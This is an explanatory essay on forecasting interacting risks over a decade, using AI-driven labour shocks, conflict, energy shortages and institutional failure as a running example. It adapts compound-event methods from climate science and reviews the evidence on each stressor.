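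The reviewers also call it evident that global crises reinforce one another, a claim that seems stronger than their findings allow. If most of the 59 publications took the idea from the same few sources, their agreement is close to the repeated evidence described earlier. The reviewers note that many of the publications cite the definitions of Tooze and the Cascade Institute.

Defenders reply that the lack of measurement is a reason to do the research. In *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, Homer-Dixon blames universities and governments for dividing their expertise by system, so that few people study how the systems interact. This is a fair answer to the charge that the concept is empty, but it doesn't give forecasters a probability estimate.

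A statistical test of the co-occurrence claim would need a lot of data. Suppose the worked pair's figures held in every country and decade. In 200 records, each covering one country for one decade, we would expect 12 to show both a labour shock and institutional failure if the two were independent, and about 14 if they were linked. Chance alone typically moves that count by two or three. We would need more than 900 records for the expected gap to reach twice the typical chance variation, even if the records were independent. In practice they are not independent, because some wars and recessions cross borders.

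To show that crises cluster more than they used to, a researcher would have to estimate how strongly they depend on each other in two periods and compare the estimates. Counting coincidences isn't enough, because coincidences also become more common when each crisis becomes more likely on its own. If the probabilities of two independent crises each rise from 10% to 20%, the chance of both happening rises from 1% to 4%, even though the crises are still independent.

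Daniel Hoyer and colleagues have compiled a database of 150 cases in which societies faced several crises, with results that range from collapse to successful reform. Such a collection is useful for studying severity, but it can't show how often crises coincide if it leaves out societies that faced only one crisis or none.

### Old entanglements and hindsight

In The Business Standard's *So we're in a polycrisis. Is that even a thing?*, the columnist Andreas Kluth argues that interconnection is nothing new. He notes that many interlocking factors brought down the Western Roman empire, and that terms such as "feedback loop" and "tipping point" already describe what "polycrisis" is supposed to capture. Drezner points to the First World War, whose troop movements helped spread influenza. Together, the war and the pandemic left a weakened postwar order open to hyperinflation and illiberal politics.

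Homer-Dixon replies with four measures of how far conditions have changed. Humanity uses six times as much energy as in 1950. The Earth now absorbs at least 0.9 watts per square metre more than it emits. The human population has quadrupled in about a century. People and goods are far more connected, with world merchandise trade up twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. He argues that systems are especially prone to cascading failure when their parts are closely connected and alike, as in a field of genetically identical corn. Cholera took years to spread around the world in the 19th century, whereas a new pathogen now takes only weeks.

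These figures are good evidence that shocks can travel faster and further, but they measure the conditions for entanglement, not how often it happens. They are also of little use for assessing a particular pair, such as labour shocks and institutional failure. Lawrence claims less than some defenders and accepts that the 1970s oil shocks may count as an earlier polycrisis. In his view, the new element is the scale of the pressure on the planet's ecological systems.

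Kluth gives forecasters no reason to assume that crises are independent, since he says there is "no question" that many of today's crises interlock. If he is right that this has always been so, history can help us estimate how strongly stressors depend on one another. Lähde, by contrast, considers the present so different that we can learn almost nothing from history. That would be more troubling for forecasting, because past frequencies would then be a poor guide to the joint probabilities and arguably to the marginal ones as well.

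Hindsight is a separate problem, because almost anyone can link the events of a bad year after it has happened. Kluth links climate change, the pandemic, supply chains, inflation, populism and war in a few paragraphs, then questions whether doing so is informative. Rakowski and colleagues found that the crises researchers listed tended to follow the news, with finance prominent after 2008, the pandemic after 2020 and food markets after the invasion of Ukraine. They suggest that this may reflect real change or a bias towards recent events. Few publications mentioned technology as a crisis, and the reviewers expect AI to appear more often. A forecaster who takes her interactions from this literature may therefore be choosing the links that mattered in the last crisis.

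Lawrence gives an example that supports this worry, although he uses it to argue for more research. He writes that epidemiologists expected a major pandemic, but nobody could have predicted that the government's response would combine with polarisation and misinformation to produce the "Freedom Convoy" protest in Ottawa. People remember that link because the protest happened, but they don't keep a list of the links that seemed just as plausible in 2019 and never occurred.

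The institute answers that researchers can track stresses even though triggers are mostly unpredictable, and its 2025 report suggests indicators for each stress. These would be an advance if researchers used them to make dated forecasts. But the report gives no deadline for its claim that some trigger will almost inevitably cause a crisis as long as stresses keep worsening, so a decade without a crisis could not count against the claim. A forecaster could make it testable by stating in advance how much a stress has to worsen and how much that should raise the probability of a defined event within ten years.

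### Crises that offset one another

The economist Noah Smith thinks that the polycrisis literature overlooks the many ways economies and governments around the world can "push back against shocks". Drezner cites this argument in a Vox article, excerpted by Resilience, a website sympathetic to the polycrisis concept, and adds that the shortages of shipping containers and computer chips in 2021 had turned into gluts by early 2023. James (2024), a historian, observed that political crises were widespread but did not show up in the economic data, and argued that such periods tend to produce innovation. Hites Ahir of the International Monetary Fund and his colleagues also found that uncertainty has hurt economic growth less since 1990 than it did before.

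Most of this evidence is about severity. It suggests that societies recover from coinciding shocks better than the word "polycrisis" implies, so the assumed 15% chance of serious harm with two stressors might be too high. It doesn't show that the shocks were independent, and the container and chip shortages did happen together. Quick recovery from moderate shocks is also limited evidence about shocks severe enough to kill 1% of a population, which could destroy the markets and governments that help societies recover.

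The Resilience article replies with the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's theory that complex societies solve problems by adding complexity, which works for a while but leaves them less able to cope later. This could be true, but it gives no date for the resulting harm. An estimate for 2027 to 2036 should include only the harm that occurs in those years.

One crisis can also make another less likely or less harmful. Rakowski and colleagues mention that Covid-19 sharply, though temporarily, cut greenhouse gas emissions. Among the four stressors, the clearest candidate is the case described earlier, where energy limits slow the spread of AI and so prevent a labour shock. The Cascade Institute's early maps of feedback loops showed only self-reinforcing loops, so someone who chose her interactions from them would adjust every joint probability upwards. She should therefore check whether either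 risk in a pair could reduce the other before she decides whether the link raises or lowers their joint probability.

Critics on the left complain instead that talk of many entangled crises hides a single cause. Strategy of Refusal's *The Mirage of Polycrisis* objects that the concept replaces structural explanation with a mass of data, and Arab News' *The global ‘polytunity’* traces today's crises to an industrial and colonial worldview that treats progress as control. Lähde answers that environmental problems, at least, are too varied to share one cause, since some forms of pollution come from a single chemical, and some biodiversity loss comes from wealth and some from poverty.

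A forecaster doesn't have to settle this dispute. A cause that is present in every possible future raises or lowers the marginals, but it can't make stressors depend on one another within the forecast, because it never varies. The speed of AI's spread creates dependence in the example only because the forecaster doesn't know which speed to expect. If capitalism or industrialisation is certain to last the decade, it belongs with the background conditions, and only uncertain changes to it can act as a common driver.

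### Counting one interaction twice

A forecaster who accepts that an interaction is real can easily include it in several parts of the calculation. The joint probability of the labour shock and institutional failure is 7.2%, which is 1.2 times the 6% expected if the two were independent. This ratio is the likelihood multiplication factor.

Suppose she reads about domino effects and raises the probability of institutional failure from 30% to 36% to allow for the labour shock. She multiplies this by the shock's 20% probability and correctly gets 7.2% for both happening. Then she applies the factor of 1.2 "for interaction" and gets 8.64%, which is a fifth too high. The 36% already included the interaction, because it was a conditional probability, but she treated it as a marginal one. If she also uses it as the marginal when calculating the probability that at least one of the two happens, she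 gets 47.4% instead of 42.8%.

A forecaster can make the same mistake without a multiplier if she believes that the stressors form a feedback loop, each making the other more likely. She may replace both marginals with the conditional probabilities, 36% for institutional failure and 24% for a labour shock, and multiply them, which again gives 8.64%. Adding a multiplier for the loop would raise this to about 10.4%. The two conditional probabilities describe the same 72 futures in 1,000, so she should multiply only one of them by the other event's marginal, as in 20% × 36% or 30% × 24%.

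Even a single multiplier can give the wrong result if its baseline differs from that of the probability it multiplies. Institutional failure has a probability of 36% with a labour shock and 28.5% without one, so a study might well report that the shock makes failure 1.26 times as likely. Multiplying the 6% by 1.26 gives 7.6%, which is too high because the 6% uses the overall 30%, which already includes the futures with a labour shock.

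The severity claim should be counted only once. If the 15% chance of serious harm with two stressors already reflects how each worsens the other, a final "polycrisis adjustment" to the total counts that extra harm again. It is safest to keep the marginals as overall probabilities for the decade, put dependence into the joint probabilities, and put any extra harm into the probability of the outcome for each combination of stressors. The forecaster should also note beside each marginal which knock-on effects it already includes.

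She can then choose which of the six pairs to study based on how much each could change the answer. A factor of 1.2 raises the joint probability of an energy shortage and institutional failure from 7.5% to 9%, but raises that of a labour shock and conflict only from 2% to 2.4%. The rarer pair deserves priority only if its link is much stronger or its combined harm is much worse.

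## How climate science measures compound events

The factor of 1.2 for a labour shock and institutional failure is invented, but climate scientists can calculate such factors from decades of weather records. Droughts and heatwaves often occur together, so separate statistics for each give the wrong frequency for the pair. Researchers call such combinations compound events. Most of them now use a 2018 definition that covers any combination of drivers or hazards that contributes to risk for society or the environment.

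*The growth in compound weather and climate event research* (Brett, White and colleagues, 2025) traces how the field's definition of compound events changed. A 2014 definition required the events to be statistically dependent, which excluded cases such as successive rainstorms with unrelated causes. The 2018 definition includes them. A forecaster of AI risks should also include independent stressors, because they can still make each other's harm worse.

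A 2012 definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also included events that are not extreme individually but have an extreme impact when they combine. The thresholds in the running example would miss such combinations. If employment fell by 4 percentage points and the rule-of-law score by 12%, neither would count as a stressor, and that future would go into the "no stressor" cell however much harm the two did together.

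### Four types of compound event

*A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events* (Zscheischler et al., 2020) sorts compound events into four types. The weather examples below come from Brett and colleagues, and the AI counterparts are illustrative.

| Type | Weather example | AI-related counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned: an existing condition worsens a hazard's impact | Rain follows snowfall | Automation causes mass layoffs in a country whose unemployment fund is already empty |
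| Multivariate: several drivers or hazards act in one place at the same time | High winds, low rainfall and strong sun feed a wildfire | Layoffs and power cuts hit the same cities in the same winter |
| Temporally compounding: hazards follow one another in one place | One flood follows another | A second wave of automation comes before workers from the first have found jobs |
| Spatially compounding: hazards in connected places have a combined impact | Wildfires burn in several regions at once | Firms in many countries automate the same jobs, so each country also loses export customers |

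The type of compound event determines what the forecaster has to estimate. For a multivariate event, the forecaster estimates a joint probability, and for a preconditioned event, the probability of harm given the existing condition, which is how the running example treats courts that are already weak. The grid of sixteen combinations handles temporally compounding events poorly, because two labour shocks in a decade fall into the same cell as one. When estimating the harm in that cell, the forecaster would have to account for the second shock and how far the country had recovered from the first.

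A disaster can belong to more than one type of compound event. ETH Zurich's *Concurrent hot and dry summers more common in future* (2017) describes the summer of 2010, when Russia suffered heat, drought and fires. The high-pressure area over Russia blocked a low-pressure area over Pakistan, which had its worst floods for centuries. Russia then halted wheat exports to Egypt, where prices rose and political instability followed. The summer was a multivariate event within Russia and a spatially compounding event across the three countries. Zscheischler and colleagues accept such overlaps, which are harmless in a typology, but a forecaster who added up the probabilities of each type would count that summer twice.

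### "Both exceed" and "either exceeds"

Climate scientists often express a probability as a return period, which is one divided by the probability per year. A summer with a 1% chance of occurring in any year has a return period of 100 years. Such summers occur once every 100 years on average over the long run, but not at regular intervals. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such summer in a given decade is about 9.6%.

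Written as a formula, the likelihood multiplication factor from the previous section is:

factor = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The factor is 1 for independent events, above 1 for positive dependence and between 0 and 1 for negative dependence. The 1.2 for the labour shock and institutional failure is 7.2% / 6%, and dividing either event's conditional probability by its marginal probability gives the same answer (36% / 30% or 24% / 20%).

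Bevacqua and colleagues (2022) used seven climate models to study summers that were both hot and dry. ENN's *Two extremes at the same time* explains that a summer counted as hot if it was warmer than 90% of the summers between 1950 and 1980, and as dry if it had less rain than 90% of them. If heat and drought were independent, 1% of summers in that period would have been both. The actual figure was 3%, according to Hufe and Hortig, which is higher by a factor of 3.

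| | If independent | With the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer both hot and dry | 1%, once in 100 years | 3%, once in 33 years |
| Summer hot, dry or both | 19%, once in 5.3 years | 17%, once in 5.9 years |
| Labour shock and institutional failure | 6%, one decade in 16.7 | 7.2%, one decade in 13.9 |
| Labour shock, institutional failure or both | 44%, one decade in 2.27 | 42.8%, one decade in 2.34 |

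A farmer whose crop can survive heat or drought but not both faces three times the risk one would estimate from separate statistics for each hazard. If either hazard alone would kill the crop, the risk is slightly lower than one would estimate from those statistics. Anyone who quotes a return period for a compound event therefore has to say whether both hazards must exceed their thresholds or only one.

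### Hot, dry summers

Zscheischler and Seneviratne drew attention to this problem in *Dependence of drivers affects risks associated with compound events* (2017). They compared average temperature and rainfall over the warmest three months of each year, using 20th-century observations and climate models, and found that hotter summers were also drier in most land regions. They then fitted a joint distribution to the two variables with a copula, which a later section explains, and found that hot, dry summers were two to four times as frequent as they would be if temperature and rainfall were independent, and up to five times as frequent in the American Midwest.

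There are good physical reasons to believe in this dependence. *Constraining the occurrence probability of compound hot and dry summers* (Sivaraj, 2021) describes two mechanisms. Dry soil has little water to evaporate, so more of the sun's energy heats the air, which is a knock-on effect. Clear skies bring both less rain and more sunshine, which makes them a common driver. Both mechanisms probably contribute, but we can't tell from the factor alone how much each does.

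Zscheischler and Seneviratne also projected that hot, dry summers would become much more frequent over the 21st century, up to ten times as frequent in some places. Much of such an increase can come from warming alone, and the factor can fall even as compound events become far more common. Suppose that 90% of future summers are hot by the old standard and 10% are still dry. Between 0% and 10% of summers could then be both. If heat and dryness were independent, 9% would be both, three times the 3% of 1950 to 1980. The factor could not exceed 1.11, which is the 10% maximum divided by the 9% expected under independence.

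In his thesis, Sivaraj selected, from 40 climate models, those in which the link between temperature and rainfall matched observations. He expected them to project more hot, dry summers than the full set, but found no significant difference on average for the 21st century under a high-emissions scenario. This may be because modelling the link correctly matters much less once most summers pass the old heat threshold. Similarly, if AI made labour shocks very likely, their marginal probability would deserve more of the forecaster's attention than their link with institutional failure.

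### Twenty-seven pairs of hazards

In *Global hotspots for the occurrence of compound events* (2020), Ridder, Pitman and colleagues extended the approach to 12 hazards, including heatwaves, drought, hail, strong wind, high rivers and storm surges. Of the 66 possible pairs, they studied the 27 that could have social or economic impacts. This is a sensible way for forecasters to shorten a list too.

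The researchers divided the world into grid cells 2.5 degrees wide and used daily data from 1980 to 2014, combining observations with a reconstruction of past weather. For each cell, they counted the days on which both hazards in a pair passed their thresholds. For rain and wind, the threshold was the top 1% of days. If rain and wind were independent, both would pass it on 0.01 × 0.01 of days, or about one day in the 35 years.

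With so few expected days, some hazards will coincide unusually often just by chance. To guard against this, Ridder and colleagues reshuffled the dates of one hazard 1,000 times, keeping the other fixed, and mapped a pair only where the real count was higher than in 95% of the reshuffled records. This test detects only positive dependence, so the maps leave out places where one hazard makes another less likely.

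A hotspot is a place where a pair of hazards has a short return period. Eastern North America was a hotspot for most of the wet pairs, such as heavy rain with hail and strong wind with hail. The coast of western Europe was a hotspot for pairs that included storm surges. The multiplication factors were also high in these places, which suggests a common driver. Short return periods alone would not suggest one, because they could mean only that each hazard is frequent there. Ridder and colleagues propose severe thunderstorms as the driver in North America and large low-pressure systems in Europe.

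The running example shows why the forecaster should look at both measures. Under independence, an energy shortage and institutional failure both happen in 7.5% of decades. That is more than the 7.2% for the labour shock and institutional failure, even though only the second pair has any dependence.

Rankings of pairs also depend on the thresholds that define each hazard. Low river flow counted as a hazard on the lowest 10% of days, while most of the other hazards used a 1% threshold. Pairs that included low flow would have looked important just because of its looser threshold, so Ridder and colleagues left them out when they compared the pairs' shares of compound events in each region. The four stressors here have marginal probabilities from 10% to 30%, so ranking their pairs by joint probability would partly reflect how the forecaster defined each stressor.

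Ridder and colleagues measured how often hazards coincide but not the damage they cause. A day of strong wind during a drought may harm nobody. To estimate risk from these frequencies, they would also need to know what is exposed to each hazard and how easily it is damaged.

### Counting each loss once

Stalhandske, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Global multi-hazard risk assessment in a changing climate*, take that further step for tropical cyclones and river floods. They introduce the accounting problem with the example of a house that a tornado and a wildfire both destroy in the same week. The house can't be rebuilt in that time, so the owner loses it only once, and adding the two losses would count it twice.

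They prevent this with a cap. For each place and year:

loss = the smaller of (the value that stands there) and (the sum of all hazards' losses there)

They then add up the capped losses over all places. An invented case with three towns, each worth 100 million, shows the effect.

| Losses in millions | Cyclone | Flood | Simple sum | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 70 | 60 | 130 | 100 |
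| Second town | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Third town | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 100 | 190 | 160 |

The cap has to apply to each town separately. The towns are worth 300 million together, so a single cap on the total would not change the impossible figure of 190 million. Capping each town's loss removes impossible losses but can still leave some overlap. If the cyclone destroys 70% of the first town, which is worth 100 million, and the flood then destroys 60% of what is left, the loss is 70 + 18, or 88 million, but the capped figure is 100 million.

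Stalhandske and colleagues use this second rule when damage carries over from one year to the next. Suppose a place worth 100 loses 50 in one year, and the next year's hazards would destroy 40% of anything standing. If recovery takes one year, the new loss is 40. If it takes five years at a steady rate, 40 of the damage remains, only 60 is standing, and the new loss is 24. Slower recovery makes the new loss smaller but leaves 64 of the 100 damaged instead of 40, so a forecaster who counted only new losses would wrongly conclude that slow recovery reduces the harm.

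For Vietnam, they compared recovery times of one, three and five years. The choice barely changed new losses, because hazards rarely destroyed everything in a grid cell, but it greatly changed how much remained damaged at any time. They warn that the small effect on new losses probably depends on the size of the cells, which were about 4 kilometres wide and did not show individual buildings.

The global analysis covers 5,000 simulated years. It preserves common drivers by pairing each year of cyclones with a year of floods from the same year of the same climate model. It also pairs years at random to show the effect of ignoring those drivers, and removes the cap to show the effect of assuming that everything recovers fully between events. The measure is the global loss or number of people affected that is expected to be exceeded once in 100 years.

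Ignoring common drivers made the global figure too low, especially in a world 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. Ignoring the lack of recovery time made the number of people affected too high, because the model then counted the same person more than once in a year. This second omission barely changed the estimate for property, because hazards seldom destroy property completely. With both errors, the estimate was too high for people and too low for property. Opposite errors may partly cancel, but it is unsafe to rely on this.

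Common drivers had the opposite effect on places hit by both hazards in the same year. Impacts there were higher when cyclone and flood years were paired at random than when they were matched, which suggests that the conditions that raise cyclone and flood losses worldwide tend to cause them in different places. The sign of the dependence can therefore change with the area the forecaster chooses. For example, energy shortages and conflict might be positively linked across a continent but unrelated within one country.

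Capping also makes expected losses depend on how often hazards coincide. If heat and drought each destroy a whole crop in 10% of years, the expected annual loss is 19% of a crop if they are independent but 17% if they coincide three times as often.

In the running example, the outcome either occurs or doesn't, so the forecaster doesn't need a cap to avoid counting a future twice. A cap becomes useful if the forecaster also estimates lost output or lost jobs, because a factory destroyed by a missile can't lose the same production to a power cut. The cap should apply to factories or industries rather than the whole country, because even a terrible decade is unlikely to eliminate all of a country's output.

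Damage from one hazard can also increase the losses from the next. Stalhandske and colleagues kept vulnerability constant, but they point out that a damaged building may be easier to destroy. Capping losses corrects the error that makes an estimate too high, but a forecaster who ignores this added vulnerability can still estimate too low.

### What carries over to AI stressors

The same procedure works well for AI risks. A forecaster can set a threshold for each stressor, compare the joint probability with what it would be if the stressors were independent, specify whether the harm requires both stressors or only one, and count each loss once. But the numbers from climate science can't be carried over. Applying the Midwest's factor of 5 to the labour shock and institutional failure would give a joint probability of 30%, which is impossible because the labour shock itself has a probability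 of 20%. The highest possible factor for that pair is 3.3.

Each factor also applies only to a particular window of time. The assumed dependence adds 12 futures in 1,000 to the 60 expected under independence. Suppose that in all 12, institutional failure begins within a year of the labour shock. Under independence, the two events would be that close together in only about 11 of the 60, so the factor is about 2 for a one-year window, compared with 1.2 for the decade. Ridder and colleagues' factors refer to single days, so they are a poor guide to stressors that develop over years.

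Measuring a factor takes a lot of data, even for weather. If 3% of summers are hot and dry, a 31-year record still has a 39% chance of containing none, assuming independent years. *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events* describes how to get more data by combining 31-year periods from 100 runs of a climate model into 3,100 simulated years. At the frequencies above, we would expect 93 hot, dry summers in that many years, compared with 31 if heat and dryness were independent, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The runs are credible because climate models follow known physics, but no model of comparable quality can simulate the next decade of AI development 100 times.

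Climate science has gaps too. Few of the 366 papers on compound events that Brett and colleagues found from mid-2012 to mid-2022 covered Africa, South America or Oceania, although the number published each year grew by an average of 60%. The dependence between hazards can also change while researchers are measuring it. Carbon Brief's *Heatwaves driving recent 'surge' in compound drought and heat extremes* reports a study in which the area affected by droughts that began with a heatwave more than doubled between 1980–2001 and 2002–23. Global warming alone could not explain the increase. Feedbacks between land and air have strengthened since the late 1990s, making heatwaves more likely to set off droughts.

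If dependence can shift within a few decades in a system governed by physics, it can probably shift faster among stressors that involve AI. The technology is new, and each generation of systems may affect different jobs or need a different amount of power. Unlike weather, people also respond to warnings. A government that expects layoffs to undermine the courts might weaken the link by extending unemployment pay, or strengthen it by using the forecast to justify emergency powers. A factor estimated from past labour shocks would include the responses of past governments, and future governments may respond differently.

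A range therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single factor. For the labour shock and institutional failure, factors from 0.8 to 2 would put the chance of both between 4.8% and 12%, while the chance of at least one would vary only between 38% and 45.2%.

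## Evidence on labour shocks, conflict, energy limits and weak institutions

The four probabilities in the running example are invented, and real evidence could support some of them much better than others. The United States has almost eighty years of monthly employment data, and its wars are easy to list. Rich countries have had almost no power cuts as severe as the example requires. The best-known figures on institutions do not measure institutional failure.

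### Labour shocks

A labour shock here means that the share of people aged 25 to 54 who are in work falls by at least 5 percentage points within two years. Official US data since 1948 contain one clear case, a fall of more than 10 points in the spring of 2020, and one borderline case, a fall of about 5 points in the slump that began in late 2007. If shocks arrive at random at a constant rate, one case in 79 years implies a probability of about 12% per decade. Counting the borderline case nearly doubles this, to about 22%. The illustrative 20% is therefore reasonable even before considering AI.

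Nothing close to that threshold happened in 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But the unemployment rate can also fall because people leave the labour force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the number in work hardly changed. Retirement and lower immigration could explain the smaller labour force as well as a lack of jobs could, and the number of people who had stopped looking because they thought there was no work fell in November. The share of adults in work was 59.3%, little changed since January.

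The signs of trouble are clearer in office jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The decline came mostly from firms that stopped hiring, rather than from layoffs. AI may be one cause, but the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

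The 1.5 million is a shortfall in jobs relative to a trend, not a count of people out of work. There are roughly 130 million Americans aged 25 to 54, so a labour shock would put about 6.5 million of them (5%) out of work. Even if every missing job would have gone to someone in that age group who found no other work, the share of the group in work would be only about 1.2 percentage points lower.

The example's definition would also miss some of the people whom AI seems to affect first. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates from the most AI-exposed college majors. Many new graduates are under 25. It is also unclear how much of the harm to young workers is due to AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review a US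 study in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.

Karger and colleagues also come closest to publishing a probability of a labour shock. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Participation was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expected 61.0% by the start of 2030, or about 59% if AI progress is rapid. The researchers then fitted a distribution to each economist's answers and averaged these distributions, which gave a 10% chance that participation will be below 56.9%,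 a fall of more than 5.7 percentage points in five years.

This only approximates the chance of a labour shock. Participation includes people over 54, so it falls as the population ages, and someone who loses a job but keeps looking for work still counts as participating. The averaged distribution is also very wide, with a 10% chance that participation rises above 65%. Better forecasts of AI progress might not narrow it much, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

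Other forecasts are further apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts such warnings with an expert panel's median forecast of 2% growth in white-collar employment by 2030.

Traders on Kalshi, a US prediction market, were closer to Amodei. The most relevant contract pays $1 if unemployment passes 10% before 2030, since a rise from 4% to 10% would be roughly enough for a labour shock if nobody left the labour force. Octagon AI lists May 2026 prices of 41 cents to bet on this and 66 cents to bet against it, which imply a chance between 34% (100 minus 66) and 41%. Unemployment has passed 10% in two episodes since 1948, which implies a chance of only about 9% between May 2026 and 2030.

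That gap could reflect real information about AI, but the prices don't look very reliable. A bet that unemployment would pass 6% cost more (91 cents) than a bet that it would pass 5% (88 cents), although it can't pass 6% without passing 5%. Metaculus's job forecasts may become more useful here. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes live questions, some conditional on no further AI progress. Comparing those answers with the unconditional ones would give a rough estimate of AI's contribution.

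### Conflict

The number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026). Rustad (2026) uses the same data in *Conflict trends* and points to several dormant border disputes that turned violent. The rise is probably real, though the numbers are small. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would be about a 5% chance of at least eight of the ten conflicts in those two years falling in 2025.

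These counts are hard to turn into a probability for one country. The Uppsala programme counts a conflict once it has killed 25 people in a year, while the running example requires 1,000 deaths. Thirteen conflicts reached 1,000 deaths in 2025, but that figure includes civil wars, which the example excludes. The same country can also be involved in several conflicts. DW reports that Israel was fighting in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon, Iran and Yemen at the same time.

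The forecaster will learn more from the country's own history. By a rough count, the United States has fought four wars since 1946 that would meet the definition (Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf in 1991 and Iraq in 2003), which implies a probability of about 39% per decade. Brazil has fought none. The illustrative 10% is therefore too low for the United States and too high for Brazil, and an average over all countries would also be a poor estimate for either.

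Long wars can also lead to double counting. Suppose 1% of countries are in such a war in any given year. Treating the ten years of a decade as independent gives each country a 9.6% chance of at least one year of war. But if wars last three years on average, each war appears in the data about three times, and the real chance is only about 4%.

Several other published figures can be mistaken for probabilities. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026) counts 103 countries that were involved in at least one external conflict in the previous five years, up from 59 in 2008. That is well over half of the countries in the index, but many probably played a small part in someone else's civil war, a type of conflict that has become much more common. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, publishes forecasts from a machine-learning system called VIEWS, which put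 the expected number of battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026 at about 28,300. An expected number of deaths doesn't show how likely a new war is, because a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of 1,000 give the same figure. The forecasts also reach only three years ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations surveys experts every year on which conflicts to worry about, which helps in choosing scenarios but doesn't give the probability of war for a particular country over ten years.

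### Energy shortages

In the example, compulsory power cuts have to leave 1% of a year's electricity demand unmet, which is equivalent to a total national blackout lasting 88 hours. During a severe freeze in February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission called the largest controlled power cut in US history. Even if the cuts had stayed at that peak for three days, the unmet demand would have been about 0.4% of the Texas grid's annual total and less than 0.04% of the nation's.

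So 25% looks far too high for the United States unless the forecaster expects something unprecedented. It could be too low for a country like South Africa, which had rolling blackouts in most years between 2008 and 2024.

AI will increase demand for power, but demand forecasts don't give the probability of a shortage. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030. Whether that causes shortages depends on how quickly companies build power stations and transmission lines, and on whether grid operators refuse to connect data centres they can't supply.

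The example's definition of an energy shortage also has a weakness. If AI used 7% of electricity and a government cut off only the data centres, 1% of annual demand would go unmet after 52 days, even though no home had lost power. As AI's share grows, an "energy shortage" could increasingly mean a slowdown in AI rather than power cuts at hospitals and factories. Excluding data centres from the threshold would keep the two separate.

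### Institutional failure

The Global Risks Report's count of countries where the rule of law declined can't supply this probability, because the example requires a fall of at least 15% lasting two years. A forecaster could get a base rate by counting past falls of that size in the index that the report cites. If 43 of its 143 countries had suffered one over a decade, the rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way if countries were independent. They aren't, so a single decade is much weaker evidence than 143 independent cases would be. V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg, has scored some countries back to 1789, which adds more decades, but it's unclear how relevant the 19th century is. Until someone does this count for the chosen index and threshold, there is little evidence for the 30%.

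### Lost jobs, unrest and war

*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) quotes Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who runs RAISE US, as saying that AI could cause enough unemployment to "destabilize our country and our democracy". Many people share this fear, and the mechanism is plausible. But a warning from someone raising support for retraining programmes isn't evidence of how strong the link between unemployment and instability is.

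Elections provide better evidence. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to Extremes*, studied more than 800 elections in 20 democracies between 1870 and 2014. Far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average after a financial crisis. They did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions or other severe economic shocks, so job losses alone may not be enough to cause such a shift. A higher vote for extreme parties is also much less severe than a lasting collapse in the rule of law. The link between a labour shock and institutional failure is probably positive, but this study gives no reason to prefer the illustrative factor of 1.2 to, say, 1.05 or 1.5.

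Researchers have tested the link between falling incomes and war more directly, but the most famous result has not held up well. War also damages economies, so a simple correlation between the two can't show which causes which. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) addressed this problem by using rainfall, which affects farm incomes but isn't affected by fighting. They found that in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, a drop of five percentage points in economic growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by half.

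In a 2011 comment, Antonio Ciccone showed that the result came from conflict being more likely two years after high rainfall. If drought caused conflict by making farmers poorer, conflict should have been more likely the year after low rainfall. In newer data he found no relationship between rainfall and conflict. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) used changes in countries' export prices instead of rainfall. Price shocks had no effect on whether new conflicts began, although rising prices made existing wars shorter and less deadly.

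None of this evidence is directly about the running example, which counts only fighting between states. AI could also cause a labour shock while the economy grows. In the rapid scenario, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected participation to fall but annual growth to rise to about 3.3%. A government in that position could afford to compensate people who lost their jobs, whereas a government in a drought or a slump often can't. So a forecaster has little reason to move the factor for a labour shock and conflict far from 1.

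### Power cuts and AI deployment

Energy shortages and labour shocks are the pair of risks most likely to be negatively linked, because a lack of power can slow automation. In its summary of the economists' written reasons, the Forecasting Research Institute lists limits on energy, chips and the speed of data-centre construction among the things that could hold back AI's effect on growth. This is informed opinion about the mechanism, since the economists were explaining their growth forecasts, not testing whether power shortages save jobs.

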